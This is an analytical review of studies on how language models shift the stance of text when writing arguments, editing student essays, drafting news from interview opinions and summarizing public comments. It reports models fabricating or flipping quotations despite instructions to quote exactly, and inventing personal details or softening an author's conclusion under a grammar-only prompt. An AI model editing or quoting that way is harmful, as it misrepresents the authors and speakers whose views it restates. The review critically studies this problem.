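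The researchers mention that this resembles science fiction about machines that resist being shut down. But when the assigned stance was "agree strongly", GPT-5.4 argued for abandoning AI all 20 times, and the human majority recognized the stance every time. A likelier explanation is that abandoning AI has no obvious mild version, so GPT-5.4 argued for caution about AI when the assigned stance was "agree". The proposition is also unusual, since GPT-5.4 flipped only 7.6% of its "agree" arguments across all 112 propositions.

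The "disagree" arguments show the opposite problem, because the exaggeration arose entirely in the reading. The human majority read all 20 as intended, but GPT-5.4 read them all as "disagree strongly". With neutral arguments, both stages contributed. One text called it premature to abandon AI and reckless to embrace it without safeguards. The human majority labeled it neutral, but GPT-5.4 chose "disagree".

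Individual annotators matched the human majority 74.3% of the time, while individual readings by GPT-5.4 matched it 47.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that GPT-5.4 is worse at extracting a stance, since people could recover much more from the same texts. However, the table suggests that most of the gap is about where strong disagreement begins, which neither the model's instructions nor the five labels define. GPT-5.4's most common label differed from the human one on 53 of the 100 arguments, and the human majority had labeled 39 of those "disagree". GPT-5.4 certainly chose "disagree strongly" for 20 of the 39 and probably did for the other 19. If so, GPT-5.4 and the human majority chose the same side, or both chose neutral, on about 86 of the 100 arguments.

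Sternlicht and colleagues had models and people score the quality of debate speeches from 1 to 5. The stronger models ranked the speeches in much the same order as people but scored the weak speeches far lower. These scores measure quality rather than stance, but they also fit a tendency among models to use the ends of a scale more readily than people do. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) tested a model that could choose only oppose, neutral or support. The model matched or beat an individual human rater in 94% of comparisons, perhaps because that scale does not measure strength of stance.

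*Beyond Polarization* also compared people and models more fairly, by leaving each rater out of the consensus used to judge that rater. In the study of AI abandonment, each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority, which gives people a small advantage over GPT-5.4. One vote in nine would seldom change the majority, so correcting this would probably narrow the gap only slightly.

Unclear texts may account for more of it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the average agreement between 13 models and a person was about 0.89 on texts that two other people labeled alike, and 0.66 on texts they labeled differently. Liu and colleagues could check for this by comparing the results for arguments on which their nine annotators mostly agreed and those on which they disagreed. Ambiguity would not easily explain the "disagree" arguments, though, because errors caused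 by unclear texts should go in more than one direction, and GPT-5.4 made the same change 20 times out of 20.

The human study is small because each annotator needed about four hours and the researchers avoided online labor platforms, where workers might have used AI to answer. But it covers only one proposition, and one with so many flips, so it cannot show how much drift usually comes from writing and how much from reading. A study with five arguments on each of 20 propositions would take the annotators no longer and give a much better estimate.

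### What reduced the drift

The researchers tried four remedies on GPT-4o-mini, which had a stance preservation rate of 0.570 without them. Adding three worked examples to each prompt raised the rate to 0.573. Reading each argument five times with the options in random order, and averaging the results, gave 0.569. For the third remedy, which they call assertion, the researchers told the model to choose a stance in words before converting it to a letter. The paper's text reports a rate of 0.589 for this, but the five success rates in its tables average 0.559. For the fourth, reflection, they told the model to compare its argument or answer with what it had received and to revise any mismatch, which gave 0.586.

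The examples were not a good test of whether examples can help, because none showed a moderate argument. There was one each for "agree strongly", "disagree strongly" and "neutral". With these examples, the model's success rate for "disagree" fell from 31.0% to 20.0%, while its rate for "disagree strongly" rose from 78.4% to 91.4%. Including both mild and strong arguments for the same proposition might work better.

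Assertion barely changed the average, but it greatly changed which arguments flipped. The share of "disagree" arguments that came back as support rose from 4.5% to 32.4%, and the share of "disagree strongly" arguments that did so rose from 10.8% to 35.8%. Only the reading prompt had changed, so these flips probably come from the different way of asking for a letter, not from how the model writes. Someone who saw only this version of the experiment might wrongly conclude that GPT-4o-mini favors the propositions.

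Reflection is the only remedy the researchers also tried on GPT-5.4, where they built it up in three steps. In the second, they told the model to check its work as an impartial third-party reviewer would. In the third, they raised the model's reasoning effort to medium. This setting controls how much the model works through a problem before answering.

| GPT-5.4 version | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Stance preservation rate |
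|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 0.996 | 0.147 | 0.703 | 0.136 | 0.982 | 0.593 |
| Reflection | 0.991 | 0.235 | 0.699 | 0.156 | 0.985 | 0.613 |
| Third-person reflection | 0.978 | 0.298 | 0.721 | 0.244 | 0.946 | 0.637 |
| Third-person reflection, medium reasoning | 0.961 | 0.722 | 0.607 | 0.666 | 0.918 | 0.775 |

The first two steps made moderate views slightly less likely to be exaggerated but made flips more common. The share of "agree" arguments that flipped rose from 7.6% to 19.2% and then to 25.2%. An author could easily be worse off overall. With medium reasoning, the flip rate fell to 1.0%, and polarization fell to about a third of its original level.

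One plausible reason is that a model doing little or no reasoning before it answers has nowhere to write a draft. The prompt tells the model to draft an argument, compare it with the stance and revise it, but to output only the finished argument. However, the researchers did not run medium reasoning with the standard prompts, so the reflection instruction may have added nothing. They also did not try medium reasoning with the reflection instruction on any other model.

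With more reasoning, however, GPT-5.4 kept fewer of the neutral views, 60.7% compared with 72.1% for third-person reflection alone. A model that looks harder for a position in a balanced text may find one in a passing phrase, such as a remark that a ban would be premature. The published tables don't show which side the neutral texts moved to, which would matter to anyone using this remedy for news summaries or public consultations.

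### How the matrices could reveal a lean

The stance preservation rate does not measure the direction of errors. A model that turned every neutral text into support for the political left would get the same score as one that turned half of them into support for the left and half into support for the right. Liu and colleagues also did not prompt the models for their own views on the 112 propositions, so their results cannot be compared with the moderate correlation that Tsirtsis and colleagues found between drift and a model's opinions.

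The matrices do record direction, and a simple calculation can extract it. Score the five stances 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and write *s*<sub>i</sub> for the score of stance *i*. The average signed change for arguments that began at stance *i* is then

signed change = (sum over *j* of T<sub>ij</sub> × *s*<sub>j</sub>) − *s*<sub>i</sub>.

Averaging this over the "agree" and "disagree" rows cancels any polarization that affects both sides equally. In GPT-5.4's published averages, "agree" arguments rise by 0.14 to 0.16 and "disagree" arguments fall by about 0.22. The first figure is a range because the tables do not separate flips to "disagree" from flips to "disagree strongly". The average drift is 0.03 to 0.04 toward disagreement.

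The average change in agreement does not by itself measure political lean. If the left would agree with half of the propositions and disagree with the other half, a model could drift left on every one and still have an average change near zero.

Some models flipped arguments on one side far more often than on the other, but they differed in which side. Qwen3-A3B flipped 20.1% of "agree" arguments and 0.2% of "disagree" arguments. Llama-4-Maverick flipped 34.0% of "disagree strongly" arguments and 0.1% of "agree strongly" arguments. Five of the nine models flipped support more often than opposition, and the other four did the reverse. If the models shared a tendency to approve of whatever a text is about, which might explain some of the drift in rewritten tweets, they would all have shifted in the same direction.

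Wording may explain some of these differences. Liu and colleagues noticed that stances often flipped on propositions containing words such as "ban", and that models sometimes mishandled arguments with several negations. Someone who agrees that casinos should be banned will mostly criticize casinos, and a model may mistake that criticism for disagreement with the proposition. As with gun rights and gun control, testing both "Casinos should be banned" and "Casinos should be legal" would separate this error from a lean on the issue.

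The neutral rows, which moderation and polarization cannot affect, are the best place to start. The researchers have published the matrix for every proposition, so a first look would not require running the models again. People who had not seen the results could mark which propositions American liberals or conservatives tend to support. An analyst could then check whether each model's neutral arguments move toward one party's positions, whether the moderate rows do too, and whether the movement matches the model's own answers about those propositions.

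Even a consistent shift in stance would not show whether the model's lean affected its writing or its reading. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) warns that the labels a model judge assigns to political texts cannot be separated from its own leanings, and in this experiment the judge is also the writer. Errors in one stage can therefore hide errors in the other. Suppose a model softens every argument against gun control and then labels soft opposition as strong. Its stance preservation rate would be perfect, although a human reader would see a much milder text than the author wanted. Training a model to raise this rate, as Liu and colleagues propose, might even reward such matching errors, which human readers would expose.

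## Essays edited by models and by their own authors

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each view came from a list of options, so there was no author whose meaning a model could get wrong. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied essays that had authors. They first had people write an essay with or without a model's help. They then had models revise older essays whose authors had also revised them, which supplies the kind of human comparison that the research on rewritten tweets lacked. (A third study found that models' reviews of scientific papers gave slightly higher scores than human reviews and commented less on clarity, but a review is not a restatement.)

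### The essay trial

The researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They had 45 people write alone and gave the other 55 a chat window with a model to use as much as they liked, though many chose not to use it. The researchers divided the 55 into light users, who ignored the model or used it mainly for information and advice, and heavy users, who relied on it to write the essay.

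GPT-4o labeled each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so it could be a rise from 10% to 17% or from 50% to 84%. The test statistic allows a rough estimate of the two proportions. Its 69 degrees of freedom mean that the test compared 71 people, about 26 of them heavy users if the whole control group was included. If the test also scored each essay only as neutral or not, the reported *t* of 2.439 implies that about 42% of the control essays and 72% of the heavy users' essays were neutral.

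On these estimates, heavy users wrote about eight more neutral essays than they would have at the control group's rate. The paper gives a p-value of 0.017 for the difference in one place and "p < 0.036" in another. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the p-value would rise above it if a human reader decided that just two of the heavy users' neutral essays took a side.

Such disagreements are likely on this question, because few people think that money is irrelevant to happiness or that it guarantees happiness. One person in the control group wrote that money can lead to happiness "for some people" if they spend it on needs such as food and medical care. A reader could reasonably call that essay neutral or in favor. GPT-4o might also be more likely to call impersonal essays neutral, and heavy users' essays were more impersonal. Readers who did not know which group each essay came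 from could check for this bias in an afternoon.

*How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, a conference abstract for the same project, describes a trial with 50 users instead of 100. It reports that people who used a model found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but it doesn't mention neutrality. If the researchers added people after seeing the first results, the p-values are somewhat too low.

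### Who became a heavy user

The researchers randomized access to the model, but people chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral essay anyway. Participants received a flat fee of $8, so people in a hurry also had a reason to let the model do the work.

Trials usually avoid this problem by comparing everyone who had access to the model with everyone who didn't, regardless of how they used it. If light users were neutral as often as the control group (42%), about 56% of all 55 people with access would be neutral. A 14-percentage-point gap between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in six, so the trial would not have shown that access to a model makes essays more neutral. If undecided people tended to become heavy users, the remaining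 light users should be less neutral than the control group, so comparing these two groups could also provide a clue about self-selection.

A second problem is how Abdulhai and colleagues sorted people. They did this before running their analyses, which is good practice, but they used the final essays as well as the chat transcripts and people's own estimates of how much the model had written. A balanced, generic essay looks like a model's work. If that appearance influenced the sorting in doubtful cases, the sorting itself would have put more neutral essays in the heavy-use group.

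The published transcripts show that neutrality could come from the user's instructions or from the model. One heavy user told the model what the thesis should be: people need some money for basic needs, but money alone cannot bring true happiness. The researchers describe the resulting essay as balanced, but the user had asked for that balance, although only after asking the model for ideas. Another heavy user asked for an objective paragraph, then a subjective one, then a conclusion, without saying what to conclude. In this case the model clearly chose the position, concluding that the relationship between money and happiness is "multifaceted".

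Abdulhai and colleagues infer that essays by people who used the model heavily fail to convey their actual opinions. However, the questionnaire before the task asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI, not opinions about money, so the trial cannot show that anyone's view changed. Asking people for a one-sentence answer before they started to write would have fixed this, and would also have shown whether undecided people were more likely to use the model heavily.

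The finding is still plausible because other evidence supports it. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) draws on five comparisons of ChatGPT's essays with students' essays. ChatGPT's were fluent and coherent but weaker at taking a stance and engaging the reader. The exaggeration that Liu and colleagues found doesn't contradict this, because they told their models which stance to argue for.

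### Student essays on self-driving cars

The second study is closer to restatement because it starts with a finished text. Its 86 essays come from ArgRewrite-v2, a dataset collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Students wrote about self-driving cars, received expert feedback and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five prompts, sometimes including that feedback. They compared each model's revision with the student's own.

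The researchers measured the changes with text embeddings, the same kind of number lists that Tsirtsis and colleagues used to score tweets. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, too many to draw, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set of texts varies most. They kept two of these directions and plotted each draft as a point on a flat map, with an arrow from the first draft to the revision. The arrow's length shows the size of the change, and arrows that point the same way indicate that different essays changed similarly.

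Both properties can be expressed in numbers. If **d**<sub>i</sub> is the arrow for essay *i*, then

average size = average of the lengths of **d**<sub>i</sub>

common direction = length of the average **d**<sub>i</sub> / average size.

If two edits each move an essay 0.3 to the right, their average size is 0.3 and their common direction is 1. If one of them moves 0.3 to the left instead, the average size is still 0.3, but the common direction is 0 because the two moves cancel.

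The models' revisions moved the essays' embeddings farther than the students' own revisions did, and in nearly the same direction, while the students' revisions moved them in many directions. This pattern held with a second embedding model. It is good evidence that models change essays more than authors do and make them more alike. The choice of drafts cannot explain the pattern, because each model edited the same 86 drafts.

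### Why a long arrow is not a changed view

An embedding reflects everything that makes one text resemble another, including subject, vocabulary and formality. If a model makes 86 informal essays formal, their embeddings may all shift in the same direction even if every essay keeps its original view. A view can also reverse with little change in the embedding. "Divorce is wrong" and "Divorce is not wrong" share nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be closer to each other than either is to that of a page of legal prose condemning divorce.

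In one student's first draft, the writer was "wary" of self-driving cars and unwilling to buy one, but took no clear position on what society should do. The student's revision left most of the text alone and added the claim that "we should not popularize self-driven cars into our society". GPT-5 mini rewrote almost every sentence and had the writer "support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology", while still declining to buy a self-driving car. The student's revision strengthened the opposition, while the model's weakened it. Arrow lengths would show that the model changed more of the text, but not this difference in direction.

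The models move essays in a common direction, which Abdulhai and colleagues believe is toward support for self-driving cars. This would be directional drift, but they base the claim on reading examples, and not all of the published ones fit it. A second student argued that the cars were dangerous and too expensive, and all five of GPT-5 mini's versions of that essay still argued against adopting them widely.

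The grammar-only version, however, changed this student's conclusion. The student wrote that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" and that time would be better spent on ordinary cars and driver education. Asked to revise the essay for grammar, GPT-5 mini wrote that the cars are "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term", and that society should meanwhile continue "cautious, well-regulated testing", although the student had cited the tests as proof that the cars create more danger than they are worth. The edit keeps the student's side of the debate but replaces a rejection of the cars with a request to wait.

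GPT-5 mini also softened an essay in favor of self-driving cars under the same prompt. The student's draft ended by predicting that traffic incidents "could eventually cease". The model's version predicted only fewer and less severe crashes, and added concerns about hacking and lost jobs. The model therefore moderated views on both sides, but two essays are too few to show which pattern is typical. Scoring the stance of all 86 first drafts and their revisions, with separate results for supporters and opponents, could show this. The essays are public, and the students' own revisions would show how much a stance normally shifts in revision.

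### How far a narrower prompt helped

The researchers conclude that models distort meaning even when prompted for minimal or grammatical edits. The wording of the prompts makes this less surprising. The "minimal" prompt, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", leaves the model free to rewrite the whole essay at about the same length. The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is narrower but doesn't rule out other changes.

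The paper's appendix gives a shift value for each model and prompt. The values below come from one of the two embedding models, and a higher value means a larger change.

| Prompt | Expert feedback included | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | No | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | No | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | Yes | 0.312 | 0.294 |
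| Expand with more detail | Yes | 0.354 | 0.383 |

Without feedback, the grammar prompt produced about a ninth as much shift as the "minimal" prompt for Gemini and about a fifth as much for GPT-5 mini. Gemini changed essays nearly as much under the "minimal" prompt as when asked to expand them. These comparisons are rough if the researchers fitted the map separately for each prompt, but the differences are large.

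Word counts support the same reading. The researchers compared how often each word appears in two drafts using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical and rises as they differ. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With expert feedback, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476 when asked simply to revise the essay and 0.570 under the "minimal" prompt, so it changed the wording more under the prompt meant to limit its edits.

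Adding the expert's feedback to the grammar prompt also roughly tripled the shift measured with the other embedding model, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Feedback on an argument calls for changes of substance, which conflicts with a request to fix the grammar. The published grammar edits seem to come from prompts that included the feedback, since GPT-5 mini added a passage on what hackers could do to the essay against self-driving cars, and the student's own revision includes a similar passage. The change from rejection to "in the near term" may therefore not be typical of edits made when someone asks only for a grammar check.

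Claude Haiku changed the essays least of the three models. Its shift was the smallest for general revisions, for the "minimal" prompt with feedback (0.225) and for grammar without feedback (0.010, only slightly below the others). The charts label it Claude 3.5 Haiku and the sample essays label it Claude Haiku 4.5, so it is unclear which version produced these results.

Someone who wants to keep their view intact would do better to ask for corrections instead of a rewrite, and to check the last paragraph. A stricter prompt that allows changes only to spelling, grammar and punctuation might work better still, but none of the five prompts in the study was like this.

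### Losing personal testimony

The student who was wary of self-driving cars gave a personal reason for not buying one: driving is "very calming and enjoyable". GPT-5 mini's general revision drops this reason. In the revision, the writer will not buy a self-driving car "now" and remains wary until engineers, lawmakers and educators have closed certain gaps. The conclusion is still not to buy one, but closing those gaps would remove the revised essay's objections without removing the student's personal reason.

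Personal experience also gives readers a reason to listen to the writer. A woman who writes that she stayed in a violent marriage for ten years because her church told her to is offering evidence as well as an opinion. Readers can ask what she saw, whether she is being fair and how common her situation is. If a model turns this into "Religious opposition to divorce can prolong exposure to domestic violence", the view is still there and may even sound more authoritative. But the claim no longer comes from a particular person, and a reader who would have believed her may ask for statistics. The rewrite also removes the moral standing she had to criticize her own church.

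The trial offers some evidence of this move from experience to formal argument. GPT-4o labeled the types of argument in each essay, and by its labels heavy users relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on their own lives. Two of the published essays by heavy users cite the same 2010 study of income and happiness, with the same threshold of $75,000 a year. A person in the control group admitted to never having been very rich and reasoned from news stories about wealthy people's divorces. That argument is weaker by academic standards, but readers can see where the opinion came from.

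In the self-driving car essays, general revisions by the models cut the share of pronouns by 40 to 60%, and the "minimal" prompt cut it by 31 to 56%. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The researchers interpret the fall in pronouns as a loss of first-person writing, which is probably partly right. But the count includes words such as "it" and "they", which also become rarer when a writer uses more nouns. Counting "I", "me" and "my" separately would test this better.

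Models can also damage testimony by adding to it. The same wary student's essay opens with a car accident in which a roommate's friends were badly hurt on their way to a birthday celebration. The student was waiting for them, not riding in the car. The draft describes the road as slippery, then lists things that can affect any driver, including alcohol. In its general revision, GPT-5 mini wrote that "impaired driving judgment" helped cause this accident, blaming a particular person, which the student never did. When asked to expand the essay, it added a memory of "laughing, distracted, in a rush" on a trip the student did not take. These edits keep the first person and sound more heartfelt, so neither a pronoun count nor a stance score would reveal the problem.

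Counts of emotional words are no better at detecting it. According to a standard word list, the models' general revisions contained 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative ones. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models make writing more emotional, but the models also removed many pronouns and words such as "the", which carry no emotion. Removing them raises the share of every other kind of word, so the counts could increase without the essays becoming more emotional.

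Authors may notice the loss and accept it. Heavy users in the trial were much less likely than the control group to feel that the essay was in their own voice (p < 0.001), yet they were about as satisfied with it. They had chosen to let the model write, so their satisfaction may reflect how little they cared about a paid task more than how people treat a statement of conscience. Still, a platform that measures only users' satisfaction with an edit would probably miss the change.

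## Minority opinions in news articles and public consultations

A person who asks a model to edit an essay can compare the two versions, but a summary of a thousand comments is harder to check because no contributor has read all the other comments. The summary also has to report several positions and how many people hold each, whereas a summary of a single political article has only one position to preserve.

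Suppose a town asks 100 residents whether divorce should be easier, and ninety say yes and ten say no. One of the ten is a churchgoer who objects because she believes God joins husband and wife. The summary "Residents want a simpler process" omits her view. "Some residents worry about the effect on children" misstates her view by giving a reason that isn't hers. A summary that counted her among the supporters would reverse it.

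A lack of space sometimes justifies omitting an opinion, but not misstating it. Reversing an opinion also distorts the overall balance more than omitting it does. If six people support a proposal and four oppose it, omitting one opponent raises the supporters' lead from two to three, while presenting that opponent as a supporter raises it to four.

A "minority opinion" can be a view that few people in the sample hold or the view of a marginalized group, and the two often differ. A landlord at a tenants' meeting may be the only person with his opinion without being marginalized, and disabled people may be the majority of respondents to a consultation on disability benefits. The experiments below test how models treat views that are rare in a sample. None compares how models treat the views of marginalized groups with how they treat everyone else's.

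### News articles written from supplied opinions

Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, had seven models write news articles from sets of ten political opinions. They took the opinions from an existing collection of matched left-leaning and right-leaning statements, keeping 7,923 pairs on 31 topics such as abortion, gun control and taxation. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each statement as two interview answers, one explicit and one implicit. An explicit right-leaning answer on abortion rights is "I strongly oppose abortion and support strict legal limits to protect life." The implicit version is "I think society should do more to defend those who cannot speak for themselves."

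Each set of ten opinions contained one, three, five, seven or nine left-leaning ones, and the researchers attributed them to invented people with names such as Alex, Brian and Chloe. Each model wrote five articles for every combination of topic, mix and explicitness, for a total of 10,850 articles. GPT-4o then scored the side taken by the headline, the conclusion and each quoted person, with negative points for the left and positive points for the right. An article counted as left-leaning if its total was below zero, right-leaning if it was above zero, and neutral only if it was exactly zero.

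When the opinions were evenly split, an average of only 11% of articles counted as neutral. This is weak evidence about the models, because an article with a neutral headline and conclusion would count as left-leaning if it accurately quoted two people on the left and one on the right. The system prompt also told the models to act as a reporter "who does not strive for neutral coverage" and let them omit interviews that didn't suit their viewpoint. The direction of the lean is more informative, and most models wrote more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones when opinions were evenly split.

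To test what happens to minority views, Yoo and Shin compared two situations:

minority score = share of left-leaning articles when the left is in the minority − share of right-leaning articles when the right is in the minority.

If a model wrote left-leaning articles 35% of the time when the left was outnumbered, and right-leaning articles 10% of the time when the right was outnumbered, its score would be the difference, 0.25. A model that followed the majority would score about zero. This is a good design because each side is the minority in some cases, so a general tendency to neglect rare views cancels out.

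The researchers conclude that models amplify the views they favor when those views are in the minority and otherwise follow the majority. But the score was clearly above zero for only three of the seven models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (0.254), GPT-3.5 (0.161) and Mistral-Small-24B (0.071). "Amplify" may also be too strong, because a positive score shows that an outnumbered left does better than an outnumbered right, not that it gets more than its share of the input. The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek trained further, while Qwen's own version scored only 0.025, so the lean probably comes more from that later training than from the text both models first learned from.

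The scores also don't follow the preferences the models express when asked directly. Before the news task, the researchers had each model choose between left-leaning and right-leaning statements. GPT-4o chose the left-leaning one 98% of the time, the highest rate, but its minority score was −0.008. Mistral-Small-24B chose it only 49% of the time but had one of the three clearly positive scores. Across the seven models, the two measures have a correlation of only about 0.07. Seven models are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results don't support the claim that the articles reflect each model's own preferences.

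Another possible cause is the tendency toward approval, which may also explain part of the drift in rewritten tweets. The prompt described the reporter's possible stances as "pro" or "anti" the topic, and "pro" is the left-wing side on topics such as labor unions and renewable energy.

### Quotations that changed sides

Yoo and Shin told the models to quote people word for word, to mark any paraphrase, and never to present altered text as a direct quotation. They still found many stance-flipping quotations, in which a person from one side appears to speak for the other. In their published example, a woman named Hannah gives a right-leaning opinion in the interviews but supports left-leaning policies in the article.

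In an invented example based on the abortion statements, Hannah tells a reporter that she strongly opposes abortion, but the article fabricates the opposite view: "Hannah wants the law to protect a woman's right to decide." More subtly, the article could reverse her view without changing her words. It could describe women whom hospitals have turned away, then quote Hannah as saying that society should defend "those who cannot speak for themselves". Readers would think she meant those women.

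The researchers report what share of all quotations flipped and how many flipped in each direction. Readers can also use their counts to calculate how often each side's speakers were misrepresented.

| Model | Right-leaning speakers quoted as left-leaning | Left-leaning speakers quoted as right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 44.9% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41.8% | 34.7% |
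| Mistral-Small-24B | 35.9% | 31.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 35.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.6% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 32.1% |

Across all seven models, the restatements switched the political side of 38% of quoted right-leaning speakers and 31% of quoted left-leaning speakers. These rates are similar, so most of the switching was not a drift toward one side. Only the DeepSeek model had very different rates for the two sides. For GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, the difference could easily be due to chance.

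The researchers say six of the seven models cited more left-leaning than right-leaning people, but this is true only of accurate quotations. When the flipped quotations are also counted, every model quoted right-leaning people slightly more often. The models had equal numbers of opinions from each side across the whole experiment, so they misrepresented right-leaning people more often than left-leaning people but did not, on the whole, leave them out.

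A flip rate of about one in three is surprisingly high for models told to quote accurately. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it also allowed the models to "combine, reorder, or rewrite statements to fit your stance". A model could take this as permission to change what people had said.

Some flips may also be errors in the labels. GPT-3.5 wrote the interview answers, and Yoo and Shin acknowledge that this step may have added bias. If GPT-3.5 weakened a right-leaning statement until it sounded left-leaning, an accurate quotation of it would count as a flip. GPT-4o also had to assign every quoted person to the left or the right, even when the quotation was unclear. In a check of 150 articles, two people agreed with GPT-4o's labels almost perfectly, but all those articles were about immigration, came from one model and used explicit statements, so the check doesn't support the labels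 for vague statements.

Searching the original interviews for each direct quotation could help show how often the models changed people's words and how often they put accurate words in a misleading context. A newspaper could automatically block altered quotations, but an editor would have to catch accurate ones used in a misleading context.

The flipped quotations also affect the results for whole articles. An accurate quotation is worth one point, a headline two and a flipped quotation three, so a single flip can decide which side an article is counted as taking. In the results, flips tend to match the article's side, but the scoring rule would produce much of this pattern by itself.

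### Summaries of public deliberations

Unlike the news experiment, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used opinions from real people. It collected answers from 300 Americans for each of ten questions. Five questions offered two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Eighteen models summarized the answers.

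To score the summaries, the researchers recruited another 4,500 people. Each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, read a summary of other people's opinions and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their perspective. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether policymakers should use it, and they compared it with a second summary. The researchers then trained a small language model on these ratings. Given a question, an opinion and a summary, the model predicts how someone with that opinion would rate the summary. The representativeness score is the predicted rating for how well the summary reflects that opinion.

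This trained judge agreed with human ratings more closely than general-purpose models did, with an average correlation of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge. A correlation of 0.48 is still too low to trust the score for any one person. Averages over hundreds of people are more reliable, as long as the judge doesn't make the same mistake for a whole group.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions. One asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and the other asked how AI had changed people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. The researchers counted only those who answered "yes" as a minority, and grouped "no" with "I'm not sure."

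All the models' summaries represented the self-identified minority less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. These gaps look smaller than they are because the researchers placed the ratings from 1 to 5 between 0.25 and 0.75, to fit ratings and comparisons on one scale. Each rating point is therefore worth 0.125, so a gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point and a gap of 0.02 is about a sixth.

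The score does not show why someone rated a summary poorly. The churchgoer might give a summary 2 out of 5 because it left out her view, because it misstated her reason for holding it, or because it described her view accurately in one sentence and gave the other side nine. In the last case the summary may be fair, since nine in ten residents disagree with her. A lower score for minority opinions is a reason to examine the summaries, but it doesn't prove that they are unfair.

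### Political lean or lack of space

A gap like this could arise because the models disfavor certain positions or because rare views are underrepresented whenever a text is shortened a lot. A second test helps to separate these explanations. The researchers used a program to find answers with unusual meanings, rather than asking people whether they were in a minority. For tariffs, the program selected the most unusual tenth of answers among people who expected a positive impact, among those who expected a negative one and among those who were neutral. One person it selected supported tariffs because they thought this would restart conversations about race.

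These unusual answers also scored lower, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. On tariffs, a preference for one side can't easily explain the gap, because the program took the same share of answers from every side. On AI, many of the unusual answers had no political content, such as one from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. When the researchers repeated the test on all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040 across models. For groups chosen at random, it was about 0.001. This is good evidence that the models' summaries neglect unusual reasons, whichever side those reasons support.

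Lack of space may also explain why the self-identified minority did worse on tariffs than on AI. The researchers suggest that this minority was smaller on tariffs. Their figures for the overlap between the two kinds of minority seem to support this, since they imply that roughly 110 people felt outnumbered on tariffs and 200 on AI.

A political lean in the model could still explain some of the gap on tariffs, which was up to 0.08 for people who saw themselves as in the minority but only 0.03 for people who gave unusual answers. The published comparison combines people on both sides of the issue. If most of those who saw themselves as in the minority supported tariffs, a model biased against tariffs would produce the same gap as one that underrepresented every small group.

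Swapping the majority and the minority, as in the news experiment, would show whether a minority loses coverage because space is short or because the model favors the other side. Researchers could give a model statements from 90 opponents and 10 supporters of tariffs, then from 10 opponents and 90 supporters. If each side lost equal coverage when outnumbered, the cause would be lack of space. If supporters lost more, the model would be favoring opponents. Researchers could also allow longer summaries, which should shrink a gap caused by lack of space but not one caused by favoritism.

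The evidence so far suggests that compression affects all models, but only some show a political lean. That lean doesn't always favor the left. Llama-3 models gave extra space to right-leaning articles when they summarized an even mix of news. No side was in the minority in that mix, so group size can't explain the result.

Vague writing may matter too. Many people who felt outnumbered hedged, and one wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs. A summary may omit such an answer because it is vague, or the judge may have learned to give lower scores to uncertain opinions. Another participant, who felt alone and unsupported, valued AI as a place to talk about PTSD without judgment. Many others also described using AI for support, so this person may have felt marginalized while giving a fairly common answer. The two methods mostly identified different people, so neither can replace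 the other.

### Sorting public comments by their reasons

Government agencies often sort comments before anyone summarizes them. US agencies invite public comment on proposed regulations, and officials may have to read thousands of replies on a short schedule. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models sort comments, using 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods stores must stock if they accept SNAP, the federal food benefit for people on low incomes. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled each comment by whether it supported the rule and stated its main argument in one or two words.

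The models were good at identifying which side a comment took, matching human labels on 92% to 97% of a sample of 150 comments with each of five prompts. However, they rarely agreed on a comment's main argument. The researchers then repeated the test with 17 fixed categories that nutrition experts had developed for the same comments.

| How the four models labeled a comment | Free choice of words | 17 fixed categories |
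|---|---|---|
| All gave the same argument | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They gave two different arguments | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They gave three or four different arguments | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

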